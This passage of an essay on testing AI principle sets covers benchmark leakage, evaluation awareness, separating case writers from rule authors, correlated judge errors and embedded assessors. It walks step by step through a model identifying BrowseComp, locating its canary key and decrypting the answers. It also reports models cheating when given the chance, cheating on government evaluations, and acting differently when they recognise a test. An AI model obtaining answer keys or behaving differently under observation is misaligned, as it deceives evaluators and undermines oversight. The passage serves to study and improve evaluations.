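One proposed reason is that the competing models are similar. Mania and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, found that ImageNet classifiers' predictions agree far more than their accuracy alone would imply. Picking the best of several similar classifiers inflates the score less than picking the best of several dissimilar ones. The same should hold for versions of a principle set, since they share most of their wording.

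A large test set helps more, which puts small sets of moral cases at a clear disadvantage. The ImageNet test that researchers normally report has 50,000 photographs. At a success rate of 80%, chance moves a score on 50,000 independent cases by about 0.2 points and a score on 300 cases by about 2.3. Someone who keeps whatever revisions raise the score can therefore gain roughly thirteen times as much from chance on the smaller set.

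The people who built image classifiers also learned little from each test. They mostly saw an accuracy figure, and they had no simple way to write the answer to one photograph into a classifier with millions of adjustable numbers. Rule authors who read the failed cases can write the answer to each case into the rules, so the mathematical guarantees for reused test sets no longer apply.

Nobody seems to have measured how reuse affects small sets of moral cases, so none of this proves that reuse ruins them. A team whose authors see only a pass or fail result a few times a year may do about as well as the Kaggle competitors.

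### Leaked questions and answers

The reassuring findings from ImageNet and Kaggle are about *reuse*, in which people learn from test scores and change the next version. They do not apply to *leakage*, in which the questions or answers reach the model, because a model that has memorized an answer can get the question right without the ability it tests.

Leakage can be severe. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports on four *base models*, which have had general training but not the later training that turns a model into an assistant. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the model's text matched both the complete question and its reference answer. By this standard, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base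 reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a programming test, and 80.1% of GSM8K, a set of school math problems. In one programming problem, it copied the misspelling "examble".

The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked item as wrong.

| Base model | Original average | Leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
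| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE drops from first place to last after the adjustment. The adjustment is harsh, because the model could surely have solved some of the leaked problems anyway, so the fall in its HumanEval score from 100% to 3.7% understates its programming ability. But the strict matching rule also misses items that a model remembers only in part, so the adjusted averages are not a firm lower limit.

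Leaked answers cause a problem for anyone who revises rules, because a model may keep following the old ones. Schaeffer and Räuker (2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro sometimes stated grading rules that existed only in the hidden tests of Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks for AI agents. When they edited a task to contradict such a rule, the model kept following the original rule. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* confirms the first finding, reporting that the model stated an apparent hidden rule while solving 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. One task required a four-part harmony in the style of Bach without specifying vocal ranges. When asked to list its instructions, the model gave the exact ranges that the hidden test checks.

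Memorized verdicts could do similar harm. If a rule change reverses the right answer to some published cases, a model may keep giving the old verdicts, and the developer would wrongly blame the new wording.

Leakage can also be a record-keeping mistake. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 to disclose that it had trained the model on both the public training set and the public test set of ARC-AGI-1, a collection of abstract puzzles. The first version had mentioned only the training set. Anthropic replaced a chart of scores on the public test set with scores on a semi-private set that it had not used in training. It could do this only because the puzzles' makers had not published all of them.

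### A model that decrypted the answer key

Encrypting the answers does not always keep them from a capable agent. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* described testing the model on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Much of the contamination was ordinary. While searching, the model came across answers that had leaked into papers and blog posts. But in two runs, it worked out which test it was taking and obtained the answer key.

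Passages quoted from *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* on the forum Tildes describe the steps in one of the runs:

1. After ordinary searches failed, the model inferred that the question might come from an evaluation.
2. It went through benchmarks it knew of. It ruled out one called GAIA after checking 122 of its 165 public validation questions.
3. It identified BrowseComp, found the test's source code online and read how the encryption worked.
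4. It found the key. This was the *canary string*, a distinctive marker that benchmark makers put in their files so that developers can keep them out of training data.
5. Its web tool could not open the encrypted file, so it found a copy in another format on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data.
6. It wrote a program to decrypt all 1,266 entries, found its question, and checked the answer against sources on the web.

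According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test*, the question's unusual structure made the model suspicious. It had not memorized the answer, so removing BrowseComp from its training data would not have prevented this. On sixteen other problems, it tried and failed to access the benchmark's materials.

The leaks barely changed the score. Anthropic later improved its detection method and flagged 11 answers in the main multi-agent run as obtained in unintended ways. When it blocked the leaks and reran those problems, the model still got 8 right, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. In a separate single-agent run, the original method had missed three such answers. The case matters mostly because the behavior could become more common, and because the same number of such answers would change the score more on a test with 100 hard cases than on one with 1,266.

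Agents that search the web can also leak test questions. Some online shops automatically create a permanent page for every search query, even when they sell nothing that matches. Earlier agents working on BrowseComp had left their guesses in the addresses of such pages, and one later agent recognized them as other agents' guesses. A tester who gives a sealed hard case to an agent with web access may therefore be publishing parts of it. The tester should either run the agent offline or treat the case as exposed afterwards.

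### Recognizing a test without knowing the answers

A model can also recognize a test that hasn't leaked, because the situation looks staged. It may then behave better than usual, or otherwise differently. OpenAI acknowledges that such awareness has influenced the results of alignment evaluations. Its *How we measure alignment* (December 3, 2026) discusses the problem together with *external validity*, which is whether results on a fixed test hold outside it.

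Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal states to measure whether it recognizes a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, LessWrong, 2026) reports the figures from the Claude Mythos 5.2 system card. An investigator reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this affected a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

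A model might notice a test and make the same decision in more careful wording, so 43% of the results are not necessarily wrong. Cheema's main criticism is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how far awareness changes the model's behavior, or in which direction. Nobody can correct a score without knowing that. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists among its limitations that awareness may be more widespread than the company believes.

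Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied six models as agents that run into warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable situations in real use, although one would expect awareness of being watched to improve their behavior. The gap was largest for models whose outputs most often misstated what the evaluation was testing. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose substantially raised its success rate, and telling it a wrong purpose lowered that rate.

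A smaller experiment seems to conflict with this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong user peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting opportunity to cheat. Adding one sentence that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behavior reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. Peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The two findings may be compatible, since the word *behavior* in the added sentence hints at what the tester is looking for. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, although it had hardly cheated on most of the tasks built as traps.

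Hard cases for testing principles are probably easy to recognize as tests. A user who mentions a heart condition, asks for secrecy, and then needs help with a diving school's medical form supplies exactly the facts a test of confidentiality requires. A model might omit the condition because it thinks the test is about discretion, or include it because it thinks the test is about safety. Either way, its answer would depend on its guess about the tester, and sealing the case would not prevent that. The problem is much smaller when human readers apply the text, but a judge model could still be affected if it guesses which version of the rules the tester prefers.

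### Defenses and their limits

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) offers advice on designing, running and reporting such tests. It explains that the matter is serious for a developer because Anthropic calls a model safer than the last one when it scores better on tests that somebody built. Anthropic also uses the scores to help decide whether to release a model and what the next round of safety training should address.

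The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published more specific advice in November 2025, after finding that agents had cheated on its own evaluations. It mainly recommends reading the transcripts. Language models can review them first, and people then check what the models flag. CAISI found the models much more reliable when they were given the intended solution and examples of what did and did not count as cheating. It considers these tools immature and expects evaluators to keep combining them with manual inspection.

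CAISI's other measures also have drawbacks. It now runs programming tests entirely offline, which stops agents from looking up answers but also prevents legitimate uses of the web. For cybersecurity tests, it lets agents install software and visit a list of approved sites. Instructions strict enough to discourage cheating may also forbid a method that a human expert would use. CAISI first told agents not to look up any additional information about a software flaw, but changed the rule after deciding that downloading the program's source code was reasonable. It also advises sharing solutions only on request, and suggests that evaluators publish data on a representative sample of tasks and hold back the rest.

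Using cases from real use can make models less likely to recognize a test. OpenAI's *deployment simulation* takes the beginnings of real conversations and has a new model continue them before its release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, models suspected a test about as often in these simulations as in actual use, which was not true of traditional evaluations. The method also predicted fairly well how often a new model would misbehave. In 8 of the 11 comparisons where the rate of some misbehavior had changed by at least half, its estimate was closer to the actual rate than the previous model's rate was.

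Replayed conversations are a natural source of fresh cases for rule authors, but they contain few of the rarest ones. OpenAI states that the simulation represents only risks above a certain frequency in current traffic, while purpose-built tests can target behavior that rarely occurs, so a team would need both methods. How well OpenAI's internal tests capture bad behavior is also a question for outside assessors such as Transluce.

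### Public practice, hidden test

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, released the safety benchmark AILuminate in December 2024. It covers twelve categories of hazard, such as violent crime and privacy. It has about 12,000 public practice prompts, which developers can use to prepare, and about 12,000 official prompts, which MLCommons keeps hidden and uses for the published grades.

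This arrangement keeps the official prompts away from rule authors and out of training data, but not completely. Testing a model that runs on its developer's servers means sending the prompts there, so the tester must trust the developer not to keep them. The first version also consists of single prompts, so it provides little evidence about longer conversations.

A two-part benchmark could also measure the difference between a model's scores on the public and hidden parts. Publishing that difference would show whether a developer had trained for the public questions, without revealing any hidden prompts. In 2024, Haimes and colleagues proposed a similar system in which benchmark makers would hold back part of their data, routinely compare scores on the two parts, and retire the benchmark once the inflation in public scores was statistically significant. The researchers noted that no platform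 made this easy.

Kaggle publishes both scores after a competition, which made the review of its competitions possible. CAISI mentions a held-out set in its advice but does not ask for a comparison of the two scores. It is unclear whether MLCommons, Anthropic or OpenAI regularly publishes the gap between them for safety tests.

With 12,000 independent prompts in each part and a success rate of 90%, a gap of less than one point would be statistically significant. A developer with 300 moral cases could copy the arrangement by publishing half of them, but at a success rate of 80%, the gap would have to reach about 9 points to be significant. Such a test would probably detect inflation as large as GPT-4's on TruthfulQA, but it could easily miss inflation half that size.

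## Keeping case writers apart from rule authors

Hiding a set of cases achieves little if the people who wrote the principles also wrote the cases, because they know the cases from the start. They also tend to think of situations their rules already cover, and to describe those situations in the rules' terms.

Suppose the people who wrote the audience patch also write a test case about a user who wants a dental appointment and has mentioned her divorce, "which the dentist has no reason to know about". That clause nearly repeats the patch, which lets the assistant pass on a fact only if the user would expect the recipient to have it for that purpose. The case is easy because the writers have already decided what the dentist has reason to know, which is the difficult part.

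Someone who had never read the patch might write a less convenient case. Suppose a user wants to tell her book club why her sister can't host the next meeting, and the assistant knows that the sister is in rehab. The patch doesn't help here, because it covers only facts about the user. In another case, a user who has just lost his job wants to ask his landlord for more time to pay the rent. Mentioning the job loss might win the landlord's sympathy or start an eviction, and it is hard to tell whether this user would expect the landlord to have that information.

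Lawmakers face similar problems. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares AI models with judges who must decide cases nobody foresaw. It cites the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who thought that people trying to regulate the future have two handicaps, "relative ignorance of fact" and "relative indeterminacy of aim". The people who wrote the patch did not foresee that the secret might be someone else's, and they had not decided what they wanted when disclosure could either help or harm the user. They are unlikely to write a test case that exposes either gap, because if they had thought of the case, they would probably have changed the rule.

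Testing rules on cases written by the rule authors can greatly inflate the score. Suppose the authors foresaw the kinds of situations that arise in 30% of real cases, and their rules give the right answer in 95% of those cases and 60% of the rest. The true success rate is 70.5%. If 90% of the cases they write are of the kinds they foresaw, the rules will score 91.5%. Writing more cases in the same way would narrow the confidence interval but wouldn't correct the error.

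### Four roles

Testing principles involves four jobs: writing the rules, writing the cases, giving the verdicts, and scoring. The scorer, a person or a judge model, works out what the rules require in each case and compares that with the verdict.

| Role | May see | Should not see |
|---|---|---|
| Rule author | The revision set, retired cases, and whatever results the team has agreed to release | Reserved or fresh cases before the text is final |
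| Case writer | A description of the product, real complaints, and a list of topics to cover | Drafts of the new text and the scores of earlier versions |
| Judge | The case and any facts or laws needed to decide it | The principles, the answers they give, and the case writer's opinion |
| Scorer | The case and the text | Which version is new, and the verdict until the text's answer is on record |

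Merging any two of these jobs causes its own kind of error. If rule authors also give the verdicts, they judge the rules against the rules' own text. In the case of the sister in rehab, an author may reason that mentioning rehab must be fine because the patch does not forbid it.

Case writers who label their own cases tend to leave out facts that would complicate the answer they have in mind. Wallace and colleagues guarded against this in their 20-round experiment by having other workers assign the labels.

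When rule authors do the scoring, they fill gaps in the text from memory. They know that by "expect" they meant what a sensible user would expect, but a judge model has only the word. Judges who do the scoring know the right answer before they read the text, and can often find a reading that fits it.

A team with only three people should combine case writing with scoring, because that combination probably does the least harm. The writers may still read the text with their own answers in mind. Developers will mostly have to work out such arrangements themselves. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) points out that there is little independent guidance even on how to write a model specification.

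### Case Repositories

One design gives most of the case work to people who are not writing rules. In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) propose building a collection of judged cases to guide AI systems alongside written principles. They tried out parts of the process on requests for legal advice:

1. The researchers collected 33 seed cases, many of them from a Reddit forum where people ask legal questions. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that sells user data asks what its legal strategy should include.
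2. Twenty legal experts met in six online workshops. They looked at the seed cases and five types of reply, from a refusal to a specific answer with facts, and named the *dimensions* that affected which replies were appropriate. For the game company, these included whether minors play the games and whether advertisers also collect data.
3. GPT-4 wrote variants of a case along one dimension at a time. In three variants of the game case, the advertisers collect no data, collect it separately, or share it with the company.
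4. Members of the public rate each type of reply from 1 to 5 for how appropriate it is and how likely it is to cause harm. They can also edit the cases.

The experts' dimensions keep the variants relevant without tying them to the wording of any rule. A dimension such as "whose secret is it?" would have led directly to the case of the sister in rehab. The process also separates the model that writes the variants from the people who judge them.

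Each seed and its variants form one case family. With ten variants of each of the 33 seeds and a correlation of 0.5 within families, the 330 variants would provide only about as much information as 60 independent cases.

A repository built this way may also leave out some of the hardest cases. Feng and colleagues want cases that can serve as precedents, and they consider a case a weak candidate if it is ambiguous or if people have no firm view on it. A tester would want to keep some of these cases and allow "either" as a verdict.

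### PolicyCraft

*PolicyCraft* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which community members write their own rules with the help of cases. A member who adds a case to a policy labels whether the current policy would allow it, disallow it, or leave the answer unclear. The member separately votes on whether the case ought to be allowed, regardless of any policy. If the label and the majority vote conflict, the system displays a warning that the policy may need editing.

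The interface keeps verdicts separate from rules. Members see other people's votes only after casting their own, and nobody can edit a case after people have voted on it. But the same members may write the policies, cases and labels, so the separation depends on them following an instruction. A built-in AI assistant also reads the policy before suggesting new cases, which makes the cases more likely to be framed in the policy's terms.

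Kuo and colleagues tested the system over three days in two university classes that two of the researchers taught. The students wrote policies on using generative AI in their coursework. The researchers randomly assigned half of each class to the full system and the other half to a baseline version without the case features. At the end, students voted on their own group's policies. A policy had majority support if votes in favor exceeded votes against by more than half the number of students in the group.

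| | Class 1, baseline | Class 1, PolicyCraft | Class 2, baseline | Class 2, PolicyCraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 22 | 20 | 14 | 12 |
| Policies | 31 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Policies with majority support | 7 (23%) | 14 (74%) | 7 (37%) | 8 (73%) |
| Average entropy of the votes | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.27 |

PolicyCraft groups also disagreed less as measured by entropy, which is 0 if everyone votes the same way on a policy and 1 if the group splits evenly. Cases that someone else had shared inspired 32% of their edits and new policies, compared with 19% in the baseline groups.

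The percentages slightly overstate the benefit of the system. In the second class, the two groups produced almost the same number of well-supported policies. They differed mainly in the number of unpopular ones, with 12 in the baseline group and 3 in the PolicyCraft group. Students in a group also influence one another, so the study is closer to two comparisons than to 68 independent results.

Support from the people who wrote a policy also doesn't show that it will succeed on new cases. Students from outside the classes rated the policies without knowing how the groups had developed them, and their ratings showed no significant difference. Some found the PolicyCraft policies clearer about what was allowed, while one thought them "a little too comprehensive". A typical PolicyCraft policy permits "very broad high-level pseudocode" (a rough outline of a program) but not step-by-step pseudocode.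 That clause may reflect a good general reason or just be another patch to the list, and readers can't easily tell which from the wording.

Neither project tested rules on reserved cases. Feng and colleagues illustrate a process, and Kuo and colleagues measure support and agreement. PolicyCraft would need only a small change to run such a test, because its votes are attached to cases rather than to any policy. The system could hide a random third of the case families until the policies were final, then have outsiders apply the policies to the hidden cases and compare the results with the votes.

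### When AI writes both rules and cases

One language model can do all four jobs in minutes, but its rules and test cases can then have the same gaps. For example, a model that doesn't associate confidentiality with third parties will leave them out of both. Starting a new conversation hides the rule text but doesn't change what the model tends to leave out. In *SciFi-Benchmark*, the same model wrote the rules and the questions, although people gave the verdicts.

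Berlin and Swanda also have AI do most of the writing of their long rule texts, which define categories for content moderation. A person gives a direction, for example that professional criticism should not count as harassment. A model then revises the relevant passages and checks them against the rest of the document, and the person accepts or rejects the result. Berlin and Swanda use models from different vendors to find unclear passages. They argue that models from the same family share biases, so their agreement does not show that a text is clear.

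They also compared three people with three models from different companies, all applying the same rule texts to 392 conversations. The models were unanimous more often. For nonviolent crime, the people failed to agree on 30.1% of conversations and the models on 8.4%. The gap was much smaller for harassment (4.3% and 3.8%) and hate speech (2.3% and 1.4%). Berlin and Swanda examined the 91 cases where the people's majority judgment of a user's intent differed from the models' majority judgment. They found that people often filed a conversation under a neighboring category or reacted to alarming words without applying the rule.

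This is good evidence that the models followed the document more closely. But everyone in the comparison had read the rules before answering. That is appropriate for labeling data consistently, but testing whether the rules are right requires judges who have not read them.

### How far models share errors

Recent measurements support using different vendors, but suggest that it helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models, pairs did so about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random choices. On another with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

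Matches were more likely between models from the same developer, by about 2 percentage points on the smaller leaderboard and 7 on the larger. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, the grades were too high for models less accurate than the grader, especially models related to it.

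Adding more models brings little extra independence. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The formula for the effective sample size of a case family also works for a panel of judges. On one dataset, the average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the panel was worth

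9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.6. Human annotators scored between 4.0 and 5.8 on the same measure across three datasets. The best single model did about as well as the whole panel on one dataset and better on the other two. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why changing vendors may achieve so little. If two models wrongly accept a share p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, they both accept

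p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

of the false claims. Suppose each model accepts 20% of them. With a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8%, and lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this only to 8.2%. Halving each model's error rate instead would reduce it to 4.2%.

The correlations in this example are the within-family and cross-family averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured for 15 open-weight models, using simple classifiers that read the models' internal activations. Pairs of models from the same family jointly accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for pairs from different families. With another type of classifier, pairs from different families did slightly worse, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. A team choosing a second model should therefore care more about its accuracy than its vendor.

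Gorbett and colleagues also offer a check that needs no verdicts. They give both models a claim and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. A tester could do the same with "the assistant should tell the club about the debts" and "the assistant should leave the debts out". The check misses any case where both models confidently choose the same wrong side, so people still have to judge at least a sample of the cases themselves.

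All three studies measure mistakes in answering questions, so they cannot show whether models from different vendors overlook the same situations or different ones when writing cases.

### An outside audit of published principles

Once a company has published its principles, outsiders can test whether its models follow them. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* (2026) describes such an audit of Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec, with seven models tested against each. The researchers followed these steps:

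1. They divided the documents into short statements that they could test separately, 205 for Anthropic and 197 for OpenAI.
2. They used Petri, the tool in which one model probes another, to put pressure on each statement in conversations of several turns.
3. They searched for single prompts that caused failures Petri had missed, with an adapted version of a method called SURF.
4. They checked the suspicious transcripts against the relevant document.
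5. They compared their findings with the company's own published report on the model.

The violation rate fell from 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0% for Sonnet 4.6, and from 11.7% for GPT-4o to 3.6% for GPT-5.2 with medium reasoning. If each statement was tested once, the GPT rates correspond to 23 and 7 violations, so that drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

The researchers could not rule out three other explanations for the improvement. The companies may have trained the newer models specifically on these documents, their training may have improved in general, or the newer models may have been better at recognizing a test. Only the first would mean that training on the principles caused the improvement. The last would mean that the models' ordinary behavior had improved less than the scores suggest.

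The tester is independent of the company, but the cases still depend on the rules because every scenario starts from a statement in the document. The audit therefore measures whether models obey the text and can't show whether the text covers what it should. A model that followed the audience patch perfectly would have no violations, and the audit would never include the case of the sister in rehab. A Claude model also acted as the auditor, so for the Claude results the case writer and the model under test were related.

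Some of the remaining failures may still be useful to rule authors. Models continued to break the rules when a business had given them a human persona and a user asked whether they were an AI. The instruction to stay in character conflicts with honesty, so the rules may need to state more clearly which takes priority. The other common failures, irreversible actions by agents and made-up figures with false precision, look more like problems of training or ability.

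### Assessors inside OpenAI and Anthropic

Some outside evaluators now work inside AI companies. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, reports in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that frontier AI companies committed in September 2026 to giving such evaluators "employee-like access". In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given this kind of access to six staff members of METR, a nonprofit evaluator. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

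OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes their assignments from the announcement:

| Assessor | Main subject |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers |
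| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including failures that existing tests missed |
| Transluce | OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations |

Transluce's review is the most relevant to held-out testing because it examines the quality of the tests themselves. The nonprofit research lab will assess how well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers intended. The pilot runs for six weeks from early December 2026, so it has no findings yet.

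Transluce's staff will work at OpenAI's offices. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' unedited reasoning. They can also read selected unpublished evaluations and many transcripts from earlier training and testing. OpenAI decides whether to grant further access, but Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and approves the staff in advance.

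Transluce controls what its report says, but OpenAI sees the report before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models, but an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. The terms of the arrangement, as quoted by Mowshowitz, bar OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. But Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses the organization's right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

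Critics consider the program much weaker than the one OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes and no access to internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She thought only two of the four could really talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the program falls short of Altman's promise.

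None of the announced assignments is to write hard cases for the next version of the Model Spec. However, Transluce may use some of its own evaluations, which could include cases that OpenAI's staff did not write. Transluce would do best to write these cases before reading OpenAI's, so that it does not copy their assumptions. Any failed case in its report will become part of the revision set, because OpenAI's rule authors can read it.

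### The case against strict separation

Outsiders can misunderstand what a rule is for. Von Arx says that employees help assessors find their blind spots. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues more broadly for inside access, because many risks depend on a company's procedures as well as on the model, and some of the most serious can arise long before release. Apollo thinks tests of the finished model could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

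This is a strong argument against keeping assessors ignorant, but separation doesn't require that. Employees can tell case writers how the product works, who uses it and what has gone wrong, as long as they don't share the draft wording and nobody shows the cases to the rule authors. When a scorer misreads a rule's intent, the mistake may also reveal a fault in the wording, since a model will work from the same text.

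Outsiders may also write unrealistic cases. Someone who has never seen an assistant's real conversations might invent a user who recites every relevant fact in order, and a model could easily recognize this as a test. AI case writers can produce nonsensical details, which Feng and colleagues ask members of the public to correct in the variants. Real complaints are a better starting point. An employee who took no part in the drafting can also screen the cases for realism, preferably before anyone scores them, because otherwise a case may be rejected as unrealistic when the rule simply got it wrong.

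The hardest objection to answer is that four separate groups need more people and more coordination than one. A small developer can keep much of the benefit by dividing the work within the company. The people who wrote the confidentiality rules could write cases for the honesty rules, and vice versa, while colleagues from another department give the verdicts. These colleagues still share a workplace and many assumptions, so outsiders should give at least some of the verdicts.

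### Measuring the benefit of separation

No published study seems to compare test cases written by the people who wrote the rules with cases written by others for the same rules. The experiment by Wallace and colleagues varied what case writers could see of a model they were trying to fool, rather than what they could see of a set of rules. The argument for separating the two roles therefore rests on general reasoning and on evidence from related problems.

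In a simple comparison, authors and outsiders would write cases from the same brief, and a panel would judge all the cases without knowing who wrote them. If the text were right on 85% of the authors' cases and 75% of the outsiders', the team would need about 250 independent cases from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But the outsiders' cases might be harder, and this design could not separate the effect of difficulty from that of bias.

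A better design has two teams each write a set of principles and a set of cases for the same product. A separate panel gives the verdicts, and a scorer applies both texts to all the cases. The results might look like this:

| | Team A's cases | Team B's cases |
|---|---|---|
| Team A's text | 90% | 75% |
| Team B's text | 76% | 89% |

Each text does better on its own team's cases, by an average of 14 points. A difference in difficulty alone would not explain this, because both texts would do worse on the harder cases. This advantage is the bias that separating case writers from rule authors should remove. AI models could replace both teams at little cost, though people would still have to settle the verdicts. Running the experiment once with two models from the same vendor and once with models from different vendors would show whether changing vendors reduces the bias.
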